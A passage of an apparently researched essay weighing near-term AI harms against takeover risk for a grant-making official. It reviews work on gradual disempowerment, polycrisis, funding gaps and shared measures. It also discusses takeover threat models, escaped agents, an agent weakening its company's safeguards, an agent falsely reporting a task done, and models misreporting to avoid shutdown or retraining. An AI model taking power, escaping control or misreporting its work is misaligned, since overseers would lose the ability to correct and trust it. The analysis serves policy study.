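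The forecaster expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, defences to improve too, and public reasoning to decline modestly overall, rather than AI driving the world insane. But he argued that even a modest decline matters, because people lose the chance to prevent a takeover some time before it happens. Slower reasoning has much the same effect as a shorter timeline. If a safety rule must be in force by the end of 2028, a government that needs twelve months to agree on it can start at the end of 2027, but one that needs eighteen months has to start in the middle of that year.

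Experiments in which chatbots changed people's political opinions support the start of this chain. The weakest step is from a more dogmatic public to worse decisions about AI, because a small number of company executives and officials make many of those decisions. The forecaster's partial answer was that a decline in reasoning within a small group could be almost as harmful as a general one. If AI researchers or the officials they advise became more dogmatic, safety would suffer even if the public reasoned as well as ever. Nobody seems to have measured whether these groups are becoming more dogmatic.

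A critic of the argument pointed out that education also makes people more persuasive, yet few people see education as a threat. On this view, the danger depends on whether AI improves persuasion faster than it improves other skills, such as checking claims.

#### Deadlock and races

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that AI far below human level can already make an existential catastrophe more likely. Such a catastrophe would destroy humanity's long-term potential, through something such as extinction or a permanent dictatorship. A risk factor is anything that raises the chance of such a catastrophe, even if it isn't one itself. The standard example is a war between great powers, which humanity might well survive but which could push the countries involved to develop deadlier weapons.

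Damage done beforehand could affect the transition in two ways. In one, social media algorithms make voters more polarised, so elected politicians become less willing to compromise and parliaments fail to pass laws on urgent problems. In the other, countries or companies racing to build more capable AI cut corners on safety, and they are still doing so when they build a system that can escape control.

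The deadlock route depends on AI causing much of the polarisation, which is doubtful. American politicians were becoming more partisan well before social media existed, so better algorithms might not make them much more willing to compromise. A short timeline makes the race route more plausible, because the companies competing now would be the ones to build superhuman AI. But voice-cloning fraud and crowded courts don't cause the race, and the official's anti-deception grant would do little to slow it.

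Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe ways that present AI could increase existential risk, but they say that AI could also help people manage such risks and that they are not trying to estimate the net effect. Their work therefore gives reasons to investigate, but it can't establish that present AI has increased the total risk.

#### Several harms at once

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI could cause one by reducing society's ability to respond to problems in general. He describes four ways this could happen:

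- Unrest: job losses and inequality make more people compete for a few elite positions. Those who miss out may try to overthrow the system, with support from a resentful public.
- Exhaustion: dealing with one harm uses up the people and money that another harm requires. At the worst points of the Covid pandemic, British hospitals had little spare capacity for anything else.
- Insulation: rich people can pay to avoid many harms, for example by using a private hospital when an AI failure closes the public one. The people with the most power to act may then have the least reason to.
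- Confusion: false information and rapid change make it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

Bales connects this to the fear of an AI takeover. Skeptics often say that AI won't be capable enough to seize power or eager enough to try, and that society could resist. He thinks these doubts are less convincing in a society already in crisis. If a few people hold most of the power and have handed much of it to AI systems, those systems need less ability to seize the rest. The attempt also becomes less risky, so an AI with only a mild interest in power might try. Exhausted and divided governments would probably react late. As a historical parallel, he mentions a theory that Spain conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power was more concentrated in those parts.

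The claim that harms will mostly make one another worse is the least certain part of this account. Bales deliberately studies cases in which things go badly, and he notes that harms can also offset one another. For example, a serious AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other accidents. He aims to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and he doesn't estimate how likely one is.

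Bales also assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to understand and respond to it. A fast takeoff would violate that assumption, though he adds that even a short period before takeoff may be important to get right. On the official's three-year timeline, exhaustion and confusion could easily develop early enough to affect the transition, but unrest among frustrated would-be elites would probably take longer to build.

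#### Collapse without superhuman AI

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after an ordinary shock. She compares the second kind to climate change, in which greenhouse gas emissions that each have almost no effect add up to a large one.

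Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public discussion, and surveillance has made people distrust their governments. AI-driven cyberattacks then shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society can't survive the combination of these harms, though it could have survived any one of them.

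One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as Covid showed. Covid spread around the world within months, but economies and supply chains recovered. It is therefore good evidence that a shock can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, which is the part of the argument that most needs support.

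On the official's timeline, a collapse in 2040 would come long after the transition. But her point that a society can lose its margin of safety before anything visibly breaks still applies. For example, an electricity company that already spends all its time repelling ordinary hackers would be less prepared for an attack by an AI that had escaped control.

#### A rough test for a grant

Reducing the risk from an unlikely chain can still be worth funding. Suppose a chain has four steps, and each has a 50% chance of holding if the earlier ones do. The whole chain then has about a 6% chance of holding. If it would raise the risk of takeover by ten percentage points, it adds about 0.6 points to the expected risk. A grant that removed a twentieth of that would lower the risk by about 0.03 points, roughly a third of the reduction from the control grant in the earlier example.

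These numbers are invented, and different guesses could easily reverse the ranking. The calculation still shows why the official needs to know not only that fraud might contribute to a catastrophe, but also how large the contribution would be and how much of the damage the grant would prevent.

### Losing control without a takeoff

The arguments so far concern how ordinary damage could make the transition worse. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary use of AI could by itself lead to a permanent loss of human control, even if AI improves steadily and no system ever rebels.

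Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also need people to work. Companies need workers, who then spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live mainly on oil revenue as a sign of what happens when this need weakens, since governments there can more easily ignore their citizens.

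AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster and more cheaply. As more companies follow, wages make up a smaller share of the economy, and the owners of AI gain money they can use to influence politics and culture. The government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. This would protect citizens' income but weaken their political position, because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

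In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to human extinction, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

The weakest step is the assumption that people wouldn't stop the process while they still could. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse but almost none that makes them better, as if society wouldn't react to its own decline. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. The people who lose work to AI are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers.

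Kulveit and colleagues' partial answer is that a government with advanced AI might predict and prevent unrest. Jedlička also accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Resistance is most likely to work early, when a strike still costs an employer money and a government still needs its police to obey. If so, the years before superhuman AI may be the best time for people to secure rules that will protect them later.

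#### Where near-term harm ends

Gradual disempowerment is hard to classify as either near-term or takeoff harm because it can begin with ordinary AI and continue through superhuman AI with no clear dividing point. Suppose a welfare agency lets present-day software recommend decisions, and each year it buys a better version and employs fewer caseworkers. Eventually the software is superhuman and nobody at the agency can tell when it is wrong.

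*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a more useful dividing line, treating disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The harm is still reversible, however advanced the software is, if the agency keeps enough trained caseworkers to take over again. Even fairly simple software could be hard to remove once the agency has dismissed them all and nobody remembers how to do the work.

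*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution might reach that point. The institution begins to treat human judgment as an expensive delay, so handing more decisions to AI seems reasonable. Its staff lose their skills through lack of practice and can no longer challenge the results. This account is speculative and concerns a future with much more capable AI. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some support to the claim about lost skills, but there is no comparable evidence for the claim that the loss would become irreversible.

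Everyday reliance on a chatbot is much less serious than any of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with chatbots, distinguishes disempowerment from simply deferring to them. Someone who lets a chatbot plan a train journey has lost nothing important. Deferring becomes a problem if it leaves a person with a distorted view of reality or with value judgments that aren't really their own. The number of people who take a chatbot's advice is therefore a poor measure of how much influence people are losing.

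This gives the official a stronger reason to set conditions on welfare software. The conditions would matter after takeoff too, because they affect whether the agency can still overrule its software when superhuman AI arrives. A requirement to keep some trained staff might help even more during the transition than before it.

#### Whether institutions were already failing

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, cultures and governments are "fairly aligned" with what people want, although they add in a footnote that this alignment is far from complete. A 2026 critic accepts most of their argument but rejects this assumption. The critic argues that American education, media and government had already drifted away from serving the public, so people will hand decisions to AI faster and be less able to notice the consequences.

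The critic offers several kinds of evidence. The share of American adults in the lowest band of an international literacy test rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. In 1987 regulators abolished a rule that required broadcasters to cover public controversies fairly. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

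This evidence is suggestive but uneven. All of it is American, and the fall in literacy spans the pandemic. Gilens and Page's data end two decades before ChatGPT, so they show that ordinary Americans had limited influence for a long time, not that their influence recently fell. Those decades could even be reassuring, since people didn't lose control altogether.

Weaker institutions are closer to failing, so further damage to them is more dangerous. But the objection still matters to a funder, because if most of the weakness has causes other than AI, a programme aimed only at AI-generated deception will repair less of it.

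### Ordinary benefits as well as ordinary harms

In an online discussion about how frightened young people should be of AI, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, said everyday harms mattered too because harms such as inequality would reduce "collective sanity" and make it steadily harder to prevent extinction. The employee also had somewhat longer timelines than many others in the field, and so expected the harms to have more time to build up.

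An alignment researcher at an AI company replied that anyone who counts ordinary harms should count ordinary benefits too. Past technologies have done more good than harm overall, as the long rise in life expectancy suggests. If AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology, people should expect the same from it.

Another participant objected that these benefits came in the long run and that wages may have taken up to a century to recover from some earlier disruptions. The MIRI employee added that rapid progress might keep society in the painful stage. Each new model could cause another upheaval before people had gained much from the previous one, while companies spent their profits on building the next one.

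The researcher doubted that investors and voters would tolerate this for long, and pointed out that ordinary people have much more political influence now than English factory workers did in the eighteenth century. Faster growth could also pay for a generous welfare state. By the end of the discussion, the two still disagreed widely about how well governments and companies would behave.

The researcher is right that anyone estimating how AI affects people's lives before the transition should count the benefits. But a large total benefit wouldn't answer the point about collective sanity, because AI could make people healthier and richer while leaving them less able to deal with the transition. A new cancer drug, for example, saves lives but doesn't help a parliament understand a report on AI safety. Only benefits that improve reasoning or government, such as a tool that helps a judge find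 false citations, could offset worse public reasoning.

### Whether three years is long enough

Even if damage to institutions makes the transition more dangerous, the official may not have time to do anything about it. One version of this argument concerns the period between AI becoming good enough to improve institutions dramatically and AI becoming an existential threat. If that period is shorter than about three years, large institutions probably can't change fast enough, even with AI's help.

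Better public debate might persuade most companies to be careful, but a single reckless one could still build a dangerous system. A government that reasons well about AI would help little if it had no power to stop that company.

These are good arguments against trying to reform a whole society on a short timeline, but weaker ones against preventing further damage. Rebuilding trust in the courts could take a generation, but a court can change its filing rules in a few months, and STOC and curl have already made similar changes.

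The coordination problem is also some reason to protect institutions, because stopping a reckless company would probably require a regulator to act and a court to uphold its decision. An official with three years could therefore concentrate on the few institutions most likely to be involved. Adding technical staff to a court that would hear an emergency case about an AI company might help the transition more than a national campaign against misinformation. Bales similarly proposes prioritizing preventing concentration of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate.

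### AI that helps people reason and govern

AI might also repair some of the damage it causes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI's overall effect on reasoning will be positive, because AI could check facts, make forecasts and give good advice. A forecasting system that had been right many times could earn enough trust for people to consult it on controversial questions.

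A critic replied that these tools depend on conditions that might disappear during a rapid takeoff. People need time to see that a forecasting system is reliable, and a fact-check convinces only those who agree on what counts as evidence. If familiar beliefs were overturned every few months, many people might reject all AI advice, and others might accept whatever they heard.

One answer to the critic is that people usually get things right when mistakes would hurt them. A driver can live a normal life while being badly wrong about the age of the Earth, but quickly learns which side of the road to use. This is more reassuring about everyday decisions than about AI policy. A voter's mistake about AI safety does almost no harm to that voter, although everyone could suffer if millions of voters made it. Regulators and company directors have stronger reasons to get it right, so AI advice may help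 them more than it helps the public.

AI could also make governments more capable, as Bales acknowledges. A tax office that detects fraud sooner has more money for other problems, and a court that sorts its filings automatically can hear urgent cases first. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that a more capable government may not be more responsive, because the same tools could help it ignore or control its citizens. A funder who wants to strengthen government before the transition therefore has some reason to favor tools for courts, auditors and legislators over tools for surveillance.

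### Harms as warnings

Visible damage might also make the transition safer by persuading people to act. Bales accepts that a polycrisis could make the public more wary of AI, but he doubts that this would leave society better off overall, because the same crises would make society less able to act on the warning.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that people are reacting. Jedlička describes early resistance that includes hunger strikes, disputes between workers and employers over AI, and attempts to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. He thinks these protests are too small to stop AI from spreading but could grow. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over escaped agents is probably more relevant to the transition because it is a government's response to failures of control. Nobody yet knows whether it will change how AI companies behave.

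Warnings don't always lead to the right response. The trading limits that followed the 2010 crash dealt with the problem regulators had just seen. Similarly, a wave of voice-cloning fraud would be more likely to lead to new rules for banks and telephone companies than to rules for training superhuman AI. Decades of scientific warnings about climate change have led to some action, but less than the problem requires.

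Public anger may also depend little on what AI has done. Jedlička notes that if people believe AI caused a round of layoffs, the political effect can be much the same whether or not they are right. He compares this to a bank run, in which a false belief that a bank is failing can make it fail. He calls a sudden social break caused by the expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity", which could come before the technology itself. People whose incomes depend on AI might then be in open conflict with people who have lost their jobs to it. This conflict could lead to strict safety rules or leave a government too divided to pass any.

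Countries are also likely to respond differently. Jedlička thinks the European Union's labour protections and stricter AI laws may help it absorb the shock better than the United States. But if American or Chinese companies build superhuman AI first, Europe could do little to control how they develop it, even with the political will to do so.

The risk that people will become complacent without harms to warn them is a poor reason to let fraud continue, because its victims would suffer and others might still not learn from it. A funder can get much of the same benefit by paying for a public record of AI incidents, including failures that caused no injury. Investigators could start one within months, and legislators could use it to spot a dangerous pattern before many people are hurt.

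## Whether work on one kind of harm takes from the other

The scarcity premise is true of the official's own budget, because a dollar spent on control research can't also pay for court staff. Many critics make the larger claim that concern about superhuman AI leaves society as a whole with less worry, political attention, money and talent for the harms of present AI. This could be true of some of these and false of others. Political attention is limited because a parliament can't debate two bills in the same hour, but a voter can easily worry about two dangers at once.

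### The distraction argument

The claim became common in 2023, after more than 100 AI professors and several company executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said the "sci-fi narrative" distracted people from problems they could start working on immediately. A *Nature* editorial that month described existential-risk stories as "fearmongering" and, according to *Big bang, low bar*, called for discussion of actual risks instead. The editorial also argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate.

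AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, has since made a fuller case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). They accept that work on near-term and long-term harms could in theory inform each other. They think this fails when one side multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because no violation of a living person's rights can then count for as much. They also point to money and influence. For example, a fellowship run by the foundation Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

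There is a good objection to counting endless future people, but the official can reach the stakes premise by counting only people alive today. The fellowship is evidence that one side had access to a powerful senator, but not that the senator neglected anything as a result. Loi and colleagues also describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could cause coordination to fail and leave a society unable to deal with existential threats. Anyone who finds this plausible has a reason to fund rights protection to prevent catastrophe, so the two sides may be less opposed than the paper suggests.

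### Testing the premises

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

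ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the worry about AI and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. Executives were already powerful, and those in the tobacco and energy industries used their influence to play risks down. There is little evidence that AI companies prefer to talk about distant dangers. According to whistleblowers, OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which a company that wanted to publicise those risks would be unlikely to do. In politics, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

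Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention to one risk can draw attention to others. But they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For example, people worried about present harms may want developers to remove biased and abusive text from training data, while people worried about extinction may think this does nothing to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues make a convincing case on investment, but their case on companies is weaker because it relies on a few examples. A critic could also drop the claim that talk of extinction gives executives power, and argue only that they may find it a convenient way to change the subject. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this would be a risky strategy, because frightened voters tend to want more regulation. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

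### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

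The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Prolific, a company that recruits people for surveys, provided all the samples, which were balanced by gender and political ideology. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

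The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests a few results would look significant by chance. An asterisk marks results that were still significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
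| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about catastrophe made people think AI was somewhat more capable of causing one, but it didn't consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the third study, all the groups still rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm.

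The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which just missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The fall did not appear in the larger third study. The plausible range for the true effect there, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. The two studies also asked the question differently, as participants in the second rated one randomly chosen statement about immediate harm, while those in the third rated all of them.

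Google searches give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. An analysis of searches from January 2022 to late 2023 found that greater interest in existential risk mostly had no clear effect on interest in present harms or in the people who campaign about them. As interest in existential risk rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, seemed to rise too, and interest in copyright seemed to fall. These estimates assume that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, and that assumption is unlikely to be true.

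This evidence does not show what happens to institutions and budgets. A participant could give every harm the top rating, whereas a foundation that gives more to one programme has less for another. The participants read five headlines once, but officials and editors have heard these arguments for years. A few such people also decide what reaches a parliament's agenda, and their priorities could shift without any change in public opinion. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes made the suitably modest claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

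### Political attention

Politicians' time is harder to share between the two kinds of harm than public concern is. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. With only four sessions, each one on existential risk left one fewer for other harms. The organisers replied that other international and national processes were better suited to harms such as bias and misinformation. That is reasonable if those processes get enough time and staff.

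But a single law or order can cover both subjects. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as with the most capable models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Together with the California veto, this suggests that attention to present harms can also reduce attention to catastrophic ones. Counting the hearings, bills and enforcement staff for each subject before and after 2023 would provide much better evidence than any of these cases.

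### Research money

In October 2025 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, asked a conference on language models to treat the two kinds of harm as a shared problem. In *Are large language models worth it?*, Carlini (2025) compares researchers to protesters outside a coal power station. Some object to the soot on their own houses and others to climate change, but both groups have the same opponents. He also reports that Sayash Kapoor now regrets writing that existential risk could "detract" from more immediate harms.

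In *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), researchers at CNTR, a Brown University centre, liked the sentiment but disputed the assumption that the two fields have equal support. They argue that billionaires who benefit from AI fund research on existential risk, while US government cuts fall hardest on the universities and civil society groups that study AI's effects on people now.

The gap in private funding is large and seems to have widened. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, partly because it now thinks transformative AI may arrive sooner than it previously thought. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen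 AI safety funders that together expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of those figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one funder passed it to another.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations, has committed $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. Most of the coalition's first pooled grants were for $500,000 (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*). Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution.

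These totals leave out a great deal of spending, including what banks and police forces spend on fraud, what governments spend on courts, and what AI companies spend on safety research. The categories also overlap. For example, Manifund counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI safety funder, but the foundation's programme includes AI's effects on young people.

A gap between two fields doesn't show that one took money from the other. If AI safety had taken money from work on present harms, funding for that work should have fallen, or grown more slowly than it otherwise would have. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, just after the wave of publicity about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on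 AI's present effects, and Humanity AI later pledged even more. The cuts CNTR describes are a real loss, but the government made them, and CNTR offers no evidence that AI safety funding caused them.

Coefficient Giving's funding for other causes has grown too. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that the foundation committed that sum to GiveWell, which mainly funds global health. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving also donates its shares in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so any gains on those shares would help pay for mosquito nets.

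Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new member of its AI grantmaking staff would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually stay in an account.

This weakens the scarcity premise where the official most needs it. If the official pays for a control project that Coefficient Giving would have funded anyway, the grant may mainly leave Coefficient Giving with more money. The same amount given to a court might pay for something nobody else would fund. But Coefficient Giving turns down many good proposals, so the official could look for strong control projects among those. An official with a small budget and good judgment about projects might help most by finding and vetting them for larger funders.

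### Careers

Carlini says he wants to recruit researchers who are making models more capable, not persuade people who work on present harms to switch to extinction risk, or the reverse. At the conference where he spoke, about 80% of the papers were about improving language models, and between 10% and 20% had something to do with safety. If the recruits come from the researchers improving models, work on present harms and work on extinction risk can both grow.

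He also argues that researchers aren't interchangeable. An economist who studies job losses would probably contribute little to a team that tests whether AI agents can escape their controls. This is a good argument about established experts but a weaker one about students, who could still train for either field.

Carlini's career shows that some effort does move from one kind of harm to the other. He used to spend nearly all his time on security problems such as altered images that fool a classifier, and he now spends about half on risks he would once have called science fiction. In his case the loss seems small, since he says the images troubled hardly anyone in daily life.

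The funding gap could also make it harder for groups working on near-term harms to recruit. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it supports to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers grants of up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. A nonprofit funded by a $500,000 grant would struggle to match this for an engineer who could either build fraud detection tools or test AI agents. BlueDot could find out how often its grants draw people away from work on near-term harms by asking applicants what they would do without the money.

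### Measures that serve both ends

The two concerns compete less if the same work helps with both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that present and future harms share two root causes. One is that developers can't reliably make AI do what they intend. For example, one health care tool was meant to prioritise the patients with the greatest need, but it used past spending to measure need. It discriminated against Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. The other is competition combined with weak accountability, which leads organisations to deploy AI before checking it properly.

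Harms with the same cause may still need different remedies. Designers could improve the health tool by choosing a better measure of need, but this would do little to control a superhuman system. Outside scrutiny is more likely to help with both kinds of harm, because it could expose a biased tool as well as a company that skips its safety tests.

People with very different forecasts have endorsed such measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three of the *AI 2027* writers in supporting independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, public information about safety incidents, and more technical expertise in government. In 2025, when the piece was written, all five thought AI able to do virtually everything people do would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project now forecasts much earlier dates than it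 did then, but the five had chosen policies they thought sensible on any timeline.

A measure that serves both ends is easiest to defend if either concern would justify it alone. The judgments below are rough.

| Measure | Justified by near-term harm alone? | Justified by takeoff harm alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Yes, for harm to customers and the public | Yes, for failures inside AI companies |
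| Outside audits | Yes, for products in use | Yes, including models still in training |
| Resilience of institutions | Yes | Only for selected institutions |
| Honest models | Partly, since companies already have some reason to pay | Yes |

Incident reporting and audits would be worth funding for either concern, but each would lead to a different design. A scheme meant to catch fraud would collect reports from banks and victims. It would miss a coding agent that weakened its company's safeguards without hurting anyone, which is the case someone worried about AI takeover would most want reported. A funder who wants both kinds of report has to ask for both from the start. A combined scheme costs more than either scheme alone, but probably less than two separate offices.

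An honest model accurately reports what it has done and what it knows. In a hypothetical example from the Asterisk essay, an agent fails to book a flight but reports that it did. A company would lose customers over this, so it has a commercial reason to fix the fault. It has less reason to stop a chatbot from flattering people, because many of them enjoy it. People worried about takeoff care most about whether a model's reports stay accurate when accurate reports would lead its developers to shut it down or retrain it. Ordinary customers would seldom notice inaccurate reports of this kind, so research on them depends mostly on concern about loss of control.

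#### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor most favour resilience, which spreads defences across society. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* sets out their argument that nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands, is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If one company's model leaks, nonproliferation has failed, but a hospital with good backups can still recover from an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later have to impose harsher, less effective restrictions.

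Near-term harms would justify this spending on resilience even if there were no risk of takeoff. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for it on grounds of national competitiveness, since a country's gain from AI depends on what remains after losses from accidents and misuse. Governments still hesitate. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because resilience requires better everyday policymaking, and rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes across society. Downes, summarising their essay, raises the related objection that resilience needs investment from many more organisations than nonproliferation does. These obstacles are a reason for philanthropists to fund early examples that governments can copy.

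Harm from an AI takeoff would by itself justify much less work on resilience. *AI 2027* predicts that defences other than alignment will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it would not support treating resilience as a substitute for alignment research. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) takes a middle position, recommending adaptation as a complement to controls on what AI systems can do. An official might justify better court staffing as protection against both near-term and takeoff harms if it enabled the court to hear an emergency case about an AI company. Faster handling of small claims would have to be justified by its benefit to the people who bring them.

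Some measures against one kind of harm would worsen the other. Carlini's example is a rule that every computer chip must report what it is computing to a government authority, so that nobody can secretly train a dangerous model. People who expect AI to kill everyone might find this reasonable, but people who worry about surveillance would see it as a serious harm in itself. Carlini thinks that, for now, society is so far from taking sensible precautions that most steps help with both kinds of harm. This will become less true if shorter timelines lead governments to consider drastic controls.

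### The ordinary tests still apply

Near-term work may be a poor use of money even if it doesn't compete with safety work. In an online discussion, one participant agreed that present harms are important in themselves but thought that emphasising this could mislead, because we still have to ask how large the problem is, how neglected it is, and how much extra effort would help. Near-term problems also tend to be politically charged, which makes them harder to judge. The participant thought the best candidates were faults in very widely used products that companies have little incentive to fix, such as recommendation algorithms that serve their users badly.

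Some of the official's near-term projects do better on this test than others. Voice-cloning fraud is a large problem, but banks and telephone companies already have some reason to fight it, so a grant would have to pay for something they neglect, such as help for victims whose losses no bank will refund. No company has much reason to help a court sort through AI-written filings, so that work is probably more neglected.

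The same test applies to control research. The harm it might prevent is far larger than a backlog in the courts, but the field is less neglected than it was in 2024, when Coefficient Giving's commitments were about a sixth of what it now expects for 2026. The field may still have too little money, particularly if superhuman AI is close. But the official can't cite neglect as a reason to fund control research in general, and needs to identify a project that the larger funders have missed or turned down by mistake.
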